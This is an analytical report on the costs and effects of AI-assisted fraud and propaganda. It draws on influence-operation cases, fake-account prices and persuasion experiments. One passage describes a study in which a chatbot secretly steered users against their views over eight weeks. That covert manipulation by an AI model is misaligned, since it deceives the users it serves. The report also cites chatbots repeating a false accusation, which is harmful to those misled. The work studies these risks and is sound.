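Use of AI rose sharply in early 2026, when many forum members started using Claude for programming. But beginners still struggled to produce working software with it, and people who had finished a program with AI often complained that they could not make money from it. If programming had been their main obstacle, more of them should have succeeded once AI made it easier.

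### How far the forum evidence reaches

These findings are weaker evidence about fraud than about hacking. Hughes and colleagues write that they learned little directly from the forums about AI in corporate and consumer fraud, which seemed to be the work of more professional groups.

The study also relies on what people did not say, and criminals who find a profitable technique have a reason to keep it to themselves. The researchers reply that useful techniques have usually led to a market in guides, tools and services, and that sellers would have advertised real successes with AI. This argument is persuasive for hacking tools, which people have traded on forums for decades, but less so for frauds that need no special tools.

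The more extreme of the paper's two scenarios for how AI might affect cybercrime is called the *Stand-Alone Complex*, after a Japanese science-fiction series. In it, someone sells a "crime gang in a box", software that does most of the work of a criminal group, so that one buyer can run an operation that used to need many people. The buyers would soon compete for the same hacked computers and customers. Some human work would remain, because the tools would break and the police and technology companies would fight back.

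In the milder scenario, called *vibercrime*, coding assistants save skilled criminals some time and let more beginners in, but the same kinds of business survive. The beginners sell fragile programs they don't understand, filling the market with poor products. Even this scenario goes beyond the view that AI only amplifies existing intent, since some of the offenders would be new.

The study found traces of both scenarios. Coding assistants had become ordinary tools, as in vibercrime, and the large networks of automated accounts and websites faintly resembled the more extreme scenario, but neither had transformed the criminal economy.

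The authors suggest, without measuring the effect, that AI could eventually increase crime more by taking away legitimate work than by making crime easier. From mid-2025, forum members worried increasingly about losing programming jobs, and some said they could no longer find freelance work. On Becker's theory, AI could push a skilled programmer towards fraud by lowering what he can earn legally, even if it made fraud no easier.

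### What would reveal the effect

Comparing fraud before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is not enough to show that AI increased it. Luu and Samuel's *Unintentional Consequences* (2025), one such study cited by Hughes and colleagues, found that reports of cryptocurrency scams and of abusive internet addresses increased after the release. But other changes since then could also have contributed.

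A better method would compare places where AI helped scammers by different amounts. Good machine-written text should help a foreign gang that targets Finns more than one that targets Americans, because far fewer scammers know Finnish than English. Suppose, with invented figures, that losses per person after 2022 rise by 80% in countries with small languages and by 50% in English-speaking ones. The extra 30 percentage points would be an estimate of what AI added through better language, provided that losses in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. A new instant-payment system in one group would spoil the comparison. The method would also miss any benefit that AI gave scammers equally in both groups.

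Records from inside a gang could show the effect more directly. Police who seize a gang's computers could compare how many victims each worker handled, and how much those victims paid, before and after the worker started using a chatbot. If some teams got the chatbot later than others, their results before they got it would show what would have happened without it. But the bosses may have given it to their best workers first, so police would need to know how the bosses chose.

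Researchers could also learn from sudden interruptions in a gang's access to AI. When an AI company bans a gang, banks could check whether payments to the gang's known accounts fall and whether payments to other gangs rise. If payments to the banned gang didn't fall, that would suggest either that it had easily switched to another model or that AI had added little to its takings. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the gang used after the ban.

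Regular surveys of the public could find the small losses that official complaints miss, but the surveys would have to be larger than Gallup's. A rise from 6% to 7% of American adults would mean about 2.7 million more victims a year, and two surveys of about 5,000 people could not reliably distinguish that rise from chance.

None of this would show whether the offenders were new. Researchers would need to link fraud cases to earlier criminal records and find out when each offender started and what tools they used. A growing share of offenders with no record would support the view that AI changes the cost of fraud, especially if they had started with a chatbot and worked alone. But some of them might be experienced swindlers whom the police had never caught before.

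## What propaganda costs to produce and spread

Propagandists don't have to collect money from their audience, so banks and money mules don't hold them back as they do fraudsters. But they do have to get noticed, and they usually have to satisfy whoever pays for the work. In February 2026 OpenAI described a small *influence operation*, a coordinated and usually covert attempt to shape what a public believes or talks about. It had six stages and defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI called it "Trolling Stone" because some of its fake accounts heckled the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone* for its reporting on him.

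| Stage | What the operators did |
|---|---|
| Planning | Sent a user in Pakistan instructions for running the campaign |
| Writing | Had ChatGPT write short news articles and batches of comments |
| Translation | Had ChatGPT turn Russian articles into Argentinian Spanish |
| Accounts | Set up Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets |
| Distribution | Commented under their own articles and under *Rolling Stone*'s posts about music |
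| Reporting | Asked for daily updates on progress |

The operation handed much of its writing and translation to ChatGPT, but this did not bring it a large audience. Its instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts drew fewer than ten reactions, although some regional news outlets published its articles.

### What a post costs to write

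Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, made an early estimate of what language models could save a propagandist who publishes short social media posts. If a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, then

cost of a human post = w / L

If a model writes drafts and the worker only checks them, three more quantities matter. *α* (alpha) is how many times faster she can generate and check a draft than write a post. *IC* is the cost of running the model for one draft. *p* is the share of drafts that she can use, perhaps after a light edit. Then

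cost of a reviewed AI post = (w / (α × L) + IC) / p

The formula divides by p because the propagandist pays for the rejected drafts too.

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour, writes 15 posts an hour and checks a model's drafts six times as fast as she writes. Each draft costs one cent to generate. A post written by hand then costs about 36 cents, and a checked draft costs about 7 cents, including 6 cents for her time. If she can use half the drafts, each post takes two of them and costs 14 cents. If she can use only a quarter, each post costs 28 cents.

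On these figures, AI saves money once she can use about one draft in five. Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 combinations of values and got an average threshold of about 25%, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. Most of that uncertainty comes from α, the speed of checking relative to writing, which he had to take from studies of programmers. If checking is only twice as fast as writing, half the drafts must be usable before AI saves anything. But even the older GPT-3 produced 16 relevant articles out of 18 in an experiment he cites, so the threshold was probably not hard to reach.

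Musser found that a highly reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70%. A model that produced usable drafts 75% of the time would save about $3 million over a campaign of ten million tweets, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. He estimated that networks linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than ten million tweets by the end of 2021.

Musser's figures for wages and output come from a few reports about Russian troll farms. One farm expected its workers to write 200 comments a shift, while people who ran Twitter accounts for an older one wrote only five or six tweets an hour. His model also covers only the cost of writing, and he warns that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts.

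### What has changed since 2023

The models themselves have become much cheaper. When Musser wrote, GPT-4 cost $60 per million *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, so a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. *Victim as a Service* (2025) reports that by October 2025 a leading open-weight model cost $2.50 per million tokens of output. At that price, the same post cost a hundredth of a cent.

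This hardly matters in Musser's formula. If the model were free, the 14-cent post would still cost 12 cents, because nearly all the money goes to the person who checks the drafts. Better writing makes more difference, because if that person can use every draft instead of every second one, the cost falls to about 6 cents at the newer price.

A propagandist saves the most by publishing AI-written posts without checking them. Each post then costs only the model's fee, making it more than 3,000 times cheaper than one written by hand. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) found that small models running on ordinary computers could write coherent political messages in the voice of an invented character, and that software could evaluate the results without human raters. His tests suggest that a propagandist could automate the checking too, but they don't show how often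 an unchecked campaign would publish embarrassing posts.

Fictional people have also become cheap to create. *MetaPersona* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, puts the cost of creating 1,000 of them with GPT-5.2 at between 16 cents and $8.52, depending on the method. A troll farm could use the same techniques to give its accounts life stories for less than a cent each.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

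DCWeekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news site, is the best-documented case of a propaganda outlet that adopted AI while already operating. Its staff were fictional, and most of its articles were ordinary news, probably to make the site look real. The operators planted invented stories among them, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media.

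For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied nearly everything word for word from a few other outlets, mainly RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. From that day, the articles had new wording but kept the facts, quotations and pictures of a story published elsewhere. Some also included the model's notes to its user. In one, the model wrote that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump, in line with the context it had been given.

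After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dipped in the two months before, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the change. They could not rule out other simultaneous changes in the operation, such as to its staff or budget, and had no figures for its costs.

The increase more plausibly came from easing a shortage of suitable material than from cheaper writing, because copying an article already cost almost nothing. When the operators only copied, they needed articles that already had the right slant, and few outlets published them. A model could add the slant to a Fox News report or translate a report from Russian state media. The operators also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

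Individual articles also mixed more topics. Wack and colleagues measured this by *entropy*, which is zero for an article on a single topic and higher for one spread over more topics. The average rose by a little over half, from 0.29 to 0.45. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole had broadened. Guns and crime also came up much more often, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. In a survey, the AI-written articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones.

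This case clearly fits the amplification view, because the same people pursued the same aim and published more. But AI also changed what they could publish, since they had no practical way to give thousands of mainstream reports a pro-Russian slant by copying and pasting.

### The argument that distribution is the bottleneck

The best-known argument against worrying about cheap propaganda comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI makes false text, pictures and video much cheaper to create, but argue that getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that AI "does nothing to reduce this cost". In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, a summary of the essay, they call AI's effect on disinformation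 "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

Their example is a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market in 2023. The picture was a poor AI-generated fake in which the bars of a fence blurred together. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well, and a digital artist could have made a better fake in ten minutes. The hoax spread because the account that posted it had a blue tick, which made the account look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it.

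A batch of tweets in OpenAI's February 2026 report is better evidence. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven English tweets from a single prompt, and six accounts on X each posted one. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57, from an account with 827. The tweets were not identical and the accounts may have differed in other ways, but wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

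The same user drew up plans for covert campaigns in Africa, some of which involved local agents and large public events. The most ambitious had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. If such a campaign also published 100,000 posts, writing them by hand would cost about $36,000 at Musser's midpoints, and having a person check AI drafts would cost about $14,000. The saving of $22,000 would be less than 4% of the $600,000 budget.

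What a propagandist writes does affect how widely it spreads, so "nothing" is too strong. Platforms and researchers often find fake accounts because they post identical text or make mistakes that a native speaker would not. Musser points out that a language model helps with both problems. An account that survives longer can gather more followers, so better text also makes distribution cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that AI may help propagandists sound more familiar with a foreign culture.

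Good text can also persuade others to distribute it. Another operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write long commentaries on African politics. African news websites published many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed. The operation's own Facebook pages attracted few readers, and the largest that OpenAI mentions had about 3,000 followers. The operators may have paid the websites, so the case doesn't prove that good writing alone got the articles published.

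### The price of a fake account

Distribution may be the bottleneck, and accounts are the cheapest part of it. Most platforms text new users a code to check that they have a real phone number. Vendors with racks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

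Verifying a fake account cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Verification is expensive in Japan because of SIM card prices and photo identification rules. The global average was $0.10 for X, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the research, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

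Paying these prices doesn't guarantee an account, because the platform can still block it. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. Success depended largely on whether the vendor used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise.

What matters to a propagandist is how many posts he gets out of an account before he loses it. If a working account costs *A* and lasts for *n* posts, then

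cost per post = cost of writing + A / n

Suppose a propagandist pays 26 cents for each attempt and 21% of attempts work, so each working account costs him $1.24. If an account posts 20 times a day for a month, that cost adds a fifth of a cent to each post. If the platform removes the account after two posts, it adds 62 cents to each, more than four times the cost of the reviewed AI text. Cheap verification therefore helps him little on a platform that removes fake accounts quickly.

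Elections also affect the price. The Cambridge researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but they found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram. WhatsApp and Telegram can reveal which country a number comes from, so someone trying to influence an election through them needs local numbers. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without most people noticing. The increases suggest that propagandists were buying, but an account costs only about a dollar, so a 15% rise would not deter anyone with a budget.

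Fake popularity was cheap even before ChatGPT. The university also cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. Each comment cost about five cents, including posting, which is less than Musser's estimate for producing a reviewed AI post without posting it. The comments were presumably crude, and a propagandist who wants believable conversation has to pay more.

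Kapoor and Narayanan's argument should therefore be narrower. Accounts and fake engagement are cheap, so the expensive part of distribution is getting real people's attention. Buying fakes achieves that only if it leads a platform to recommend the post or a real person with followers to share it.

### GoLaxy and the firms that sell influence

AI could ease this bottleneck by running fake accounts so convincing that real people befriend them. A Chinese company called GoLaxy appears to have been trying to do this. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of what seemed to be the company's internal papers. Goldstein and Brett Benson, a political scientist also at Vanderbilt, later published the files as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

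According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the documents describe GoLaxy as a business with nearly 1,000 employees and ties to Chinese military and civilian intelligence. Its system collects people's posts, builds psychological profiles from them and uses a DeepSeek model to run invented characters who adapt to the person they are talking to. Ten years earlier, Goldstein had sorted people into groups by 10 or 20 characteristics, such as region and income, and that had seemed good enough. GoLaxy aimed to tailor each character to a single target. If this worked at scale, it would plausibly be a new kind of act, since no propaganda office could afford a human companion for every voter.

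The files contain profiles of more than 2,000 American public figures, including 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy allegedly used its characters before Taiwan's 2024 election and against critics of Hong Kong's national security law. The company denied the claims, and Axios said it could not independently verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, August 2025).

In the same article C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the firm Alethea, says that AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell such services. If he is right, propaganda is attracting new offenders, as the cost view predicts. GoLaxy is not one of them. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, traces the company's sale of software for monitoring public opinion back to 2009. The market grew after 2016, when China's government made officials at every level responsible for responding quickly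 to public anger online. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices began buying these services, and many firms now compete to supply them.

AI matters more to these firms' expansion abroad. Companies that could easily hire people to comment in Chinese had trouble finding staff who could do it in other languages, and a language model reduces the need for such staff. Ohlberg reports that even small Chinese cities with little international exposure now want suppliers who can watch Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts there. She attributes this mainly to officials' fear that a scandal at home might start or spread abroad. Officials had that fear before language models existed, but a small city could hardly have paid for a team of linguists to act on it.

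The GoLaxy papers also describe the company's difficulties. Western platforms were good at spotting accounts that acted together, so the company gave up bulk automation and imitated individual people. Each character posted from one device with a stable internet address and kept to one time zone, which made the accounts harder to detect but more expensive to multiply. The company also had trouble creating characters on Facebook and was short of money. These admissions are more credible than the claims about what the system could do, because a firm has reason to exaggerate its abilities to customers but little reason to invent weaknesses.

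As of April 2026, systems that ran without people seemed to be mostly in testing. Most of the software that Ohlberg describes manages human commenters. One product, called "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, time the comments and track the commenters' work. Such tools make planning and reporting cheaper, but people still have to do the commenting. In China that labour can be almost free, because the Communist Youth League has organised some 20 million part-time volunteers. Using a model that writes comments for a hundredth of a cent saves very little money when unpaid students can write them.

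Musser adds that some employers may not want to save labour. A private contractor keeps what it saves, but a government office whose standing depends on the size of its staff could lose by automating. Governments spent at least $60 million on private influence firms between January 2019 and November 2020, according to research he cites. If more of the work moves to such firms, they should adopt AI faster than ministries.

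### China's "cyber special operations"

A large state operation can use AI heavily and still employ many people. OpenAI learned of one in late 2025 from a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to edit status reports on what he called "cyber special operations". The operations targeted critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad. One report referred to 300 operators in his province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It could not confirm all the user's claims but found online posts and hashtags that closely matched some of them.

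The teams appear to have used AI throughout, for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork. They seem to have run most of it on their own computers, with open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. They used ChatGPT mainly to polish reports to superiors. In October 2025 the user also asked it to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month he asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently started without its help.

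Writing posts for foreign platforms would not have kept all those staff busy. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western sites. At Musser's rate of 15 posts an hour, 300 people could write those by hand in about 11 hours. The teams also made millions of posts on Chinese networks, which would take the same 300 people weeks or months to write, so AI may have saved them substantial labour there. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how many people did this work before the models arrived. An older Russian operation also had a large staff for its recorded output. During the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Unless that count misses much of what they wrote, they spent most of their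 time on something else.

In the Chinese case, the user listed more than 100 tactics, many of which relied more on patience or physical presence than on writing. Operators provoked a dissident on X into arguing, then reported his replies to the platform thousands of times for breaking its rules. They set up fake accounts in his name so that people searching for him would find the wrong one. Officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures. In the United States, operators reportedly posed as immigration officials to frighten a dissident into silence.

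Distribution remained difficult even with this much labour. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within days. The most popular picture OpenAI found from that campaign on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. Of the unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments. If people had checked AI drafts for all 50,000 at 14 cents each, the text would have cost about $7,000, or at least $47 for every post that reached that level. Writing the posts by hand would have raised that figure to about $120. Either way, the text would have cost little compared with the wages of 300 people.

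## Whether cheaper propaganda has more effect

A propaganda office can publish more without influencing anyone. Researchers can measure its success in four ways. *Output* is the number of posts or articles it publishes, and *views* are the number of times people see them. *Changed beliefs* are opinions that readers would not otherwise hold. *Changed topics* are subjects that people would not otherwise discuss, whether or not they agree with the propagandist. AI directly lowers the cost of output, but the other three measures depend on how people respond.

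In an invented example, a website publishes 100 articles a month, each gets 1,000 readers, and one reader in 50 changes her mind, so the site makes 2,000 converts a month. It then adopts AI and publishes 240 articles, but its audience still reads 100,000 articles a month in total. Each article now gets about 417 readers, and the site still makes 2,000 converts. A study of output would find a rise of 140%, while a study of views or beliefs would find no change. A story can also change what people talk about without changing many beliefs, as when people share a ridiculous story to mock it.

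### What people believe after reading or chatting

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 8,221 Americans in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three new ones on each subject. One of the originals claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Among people who had not read an article on a subject, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original and 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 version. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended point, and without them the remaining gap was small enough to be chance.

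Wack and colleagues made a similar comparison with articles from DCWeekly, the Russian site that published 2.4 times as much after it adopted AI. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site had copied and ten it had rewritten with AI. Both kinds made readers much more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The effect was slightly larger for the copied articles, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible either way and were no less willing to share the AI versions.

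So AI made these articles cheaper without making them noticeably better or worse. Any larger effect on beliefs would have to come from more people reading them, and neither survey measured readership.

Unlike an article, a language model can also respond to a reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved their ratings 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model, a difference of about three points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

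They also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on more than 56,000 conversations with paid participants. A propagandist could run the small model cheaply, but would first have to pay for something like that training.

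Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. That is discouraging for a firm like GoLaxy, whose documents describe building a psychological profile of each target, though the experiment tested only single conversations and GoLaxy's characters were supposed to befriend people over time. Supplying many facts, or claims that sounded like facts, increased persuasion the most. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive feature they had tested would produce a 26.5-point shift in people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

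Talking with an AI can also change how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. The models changed participants' attitudes even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

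Some people act on what a model tells them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports an experiment in which models urged people to sign one of eight real British petitions. Participants could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished signing, but they still found sizeable effects.

### Why these effects shrink outside a survey

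A political message has to reach a person before it can persuade her. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call these steps *receiving* and *accepting* the message. In simple terms,

effect on the public = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

Survey experiments pay people to receive a message, so they measure how persuasive it is to those people but not how many people it would normally reach. If a chatbot persuades 10% of the people who talk to it, but only 2% of voters do, it persuades two voters in 1,000. An advertisement that persuades 1% of its viewers and reaches half of voters persuades five in 1,000.

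Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 10,417 people in total. In one, a conversation with Claude and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 13 percentage points. In the other, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as the chatbot. This comparison is more direct than Lin and colleagues' because a single experiment randomly assigned people to either an advertisement or a chatbot. However, it tested persuasion about policies, not candidates.

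They then estimated the cost of each method, including what a campaign would pay to get voters' attention. Persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaigning. The total falls by only a quarter to a half, even though the conversation itself costs almost nothing, because most of the money goes on getting attention. They also judged that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

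A crowded feed also weakens the second factor. Survey participants read an article to the end and answer a question straight afterwards, whereas someone on a phone can scroll past after three words, may next see a post that contradicts it, and may not vote for months. The articles in the early surveys also had little competition. Few Americans had a settled opinion on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to pay for a wall, so one article could supply most of what a reader knew about it.

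Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert and open persuasion in one experiment. They built a chatbot with ordinary features such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

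Eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hints would have shifted about 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation about 21 in 100.

The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that steered them towards economics, but 40% of the group meant to receive hints never saw the subject mentioned. Those who did see it changed their views only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation, perhaps because a typical conversation devoted 54 words to it. The group given hints also rated the chatbot as more biased than the other participants did, and were less willing to keep using it or to recommend it.

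The experiment imitates an AI company that secretly steers its own product, so its results apply less to a troll farm. A troll farm is at a disadvantage in most respects, since it has no loyal users who return ten times a week. But a fake friend can bring up politics at any time, while this chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on fake friends, and doing so without people's knowledge would be hard to justify.

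### Campaigns that used the same tool with different results

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to rate how far material from the influence operations it finds has spread. Its ratings of four operations in 2026 differ widely, although all four operations used ChatGPT to write.

| Operation | Rating | Who distributed the material |
|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" (probably Chinese) | 1 | Probably fake accounts on X |
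| "Fish Food" (probably Russian) | Top of 3 | Established accounts on X and Telegram, some with large followings |
| "No Bell" (probably Russian) | Low 4 | African news websites |

The batch of tweets whose views varied so widely between accounts came from the operation "Fish Food". It also supplied text to the Rybar network, whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI did not see any mainstream news outlet pick up the material. "No Bell" had hardly any followers of its own but ranked higher, because editors published articles under the name of its invented scholar, Dr Godsin.

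The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posted comic strips and comments about rising electricity prices alongside links to genuine news stories about them. "Tech and Tariffs" mocked American trade policy, and a connected network of accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Its conclusion that they failed is more credible because OpenAI depends on data centres and was itself a target, which gave it reasons to present the campaigns as dangerous.

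The operators also tried to reach a YouTuber's audience. Posing as Chinese immigrants in America, they used ChatGPT to write messages urging the YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI thought the tactic was new. It costs little more than generating the messages, and if it worked, it would reach people who would never follow a fake account.

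### Whether demand is the real limit

Some sceptics go further and argue that better distribution would not help much either, because demand, not supply, limits what propaganda can do. In their view, people mostly read and share false stories that suit what they already think, and the internet supplied more of those than anyone could read long before ChatGPT, so one more false story would take its readers from another and leave the total effect unchanged.

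Earlier research on Russian trolls gives the argument some support. Studies found no difference in political attitudes or voting between Twitter users who had seen the trolls' posts and similar users who had not. The data centre campaign complicates the argument. Many Americans were worried about their electricity bills, so there was demand, but almost nobody saw the campaign's posts.

In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) tested something close to the demand argument. They studied Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that included DCWeekly. The campaign invents stories and moves them from obscure sources to more respectable ones until ordinary people repeat them. Between July 2023 and December 2024 it released 11 false stories about luxuries that President Zelensky or his wife had supposedly bought, including yachts, a Bugatti and a million dollars of Cartier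 jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before, so the researchers could track each story by its keywords.

For each story, they compared the four weeks before its release with the weeks after, using counts of X posts about the Zelenskys and Google's figures on the popularity of search terms. They also had a language model read 40,000 of the posts and judge whether each accused Zelensky of corruption in any way. The table shows the averages for the 11 stories.

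| Period | Posts about the Zelenskys that mention the story | Posts that accuse him of corruption | Searches about them that mention the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | 7.6% | 17.0% | 5.4% |
| One week later | 0.9% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Two weeks later | 1.6% | 9.6% | 0.9% |

X carried about 75,000 posts a day that mentioned the couple, so 7.6% of an average week would be roughly 40,000 posts. The second column matters most for the demand argument, because the share of posts about corruption rose from about 10% to 17%. That share would have stayed about the same if the false stories had merely replaced other accusations, so a new supply of stories did increase the total.

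But the increase lasted only a week. People who disliked Zelensky went back to accusing him about as often as before, which suggests that demand sets the usual level and a new story can raise it only briefly. Linvill described the audience similarly in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), saying that influencers push each story into "communities that want to believe" it. The campaign made up for the brief effect of each story by releasing more of them, about one a week across all its targets. Warren and colleagues estimate that its 11 stories about luxuries made accusations of corruption about a tenth more common over the 18 months than they would otherwise have been.

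These estimates assume that no other news about Zelensky's finances broke in the same weeks. With 11 releases, one or two coincidences would not explain the pattern, though they could change the averages. Fake accounts may have posted some of the material, but the results were similar or stronger when the researchers removed the accounts with the fewest followers, and bots are unlikely to search Google. The language model's classifications matched those of human readers on 73% of posts, so the corruption figures are approximate.

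The study also didn't measure beliefs. Warren and colleagues argue that propaganda may not need to change them, because politicians watch what their supporters are discussing. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, for example, linked to the yacht story as a reason not to fund Ukraine. Warren and colleagues also think the older studies may have missed an effect. Those studies would count someone who heard about the yachts from a friend, but never saw the original post, as unexposed. If she changed her mind too, the exposed and unexposed groups would look alike. This is a plausible explanation of why studies might miss an effect, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

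It is also hard to credit AI with the campaign's success. One person could write 11 short stories in a few days without help. Viginum, a French government agency, examined 77 of the campaign's stories and found that paid influencers did most of the spreading, with no widespread use of fake accounts. Influencers may be cheap to hire. Warren and colleagues cite a CNN report in which a pro-Trump influencer said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. At that price, a small operation could afford ten influencers for $1,000, with or without a language model. AI may have helped DCWeekly look like a real newspaper, but the study cannot separate that contribution from other causes of the campaign's success.

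### The 2026 midterms and a new way to spread a story

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting for the American midterm elections began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, and other researchers traced it to the Russian group Storm-1516, which had made a similar false accusation against the Democratic politician Tim Walz in the 2024 election.

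By the next morning, Google's Gemini, the AI summaries above Google's search results and Microsoft's Copilot were all repeating the accusation, according to the monitoring company NewsGuard. The Google summary cited sources that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the American government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, concludes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that AI has become a way to distribute propaganda as well as to make it. If she is right, propagandists might be able to reach people without accounts, followers or influencers. Most AI-written propaganda has stayed obscure because it lacked them.

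The Talarico case supports a narrower claim. The video reached its 850,000 viewers through X in the ordinary way. NewsGuard then asked the chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico, a question that would mostly occur to someone who had already heard the story. The chatbot made the accusation more believable to such a person, because it came as an answer from a familiar product rather than a post from a stranger. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the chatbot affected acceptance more than receipt.

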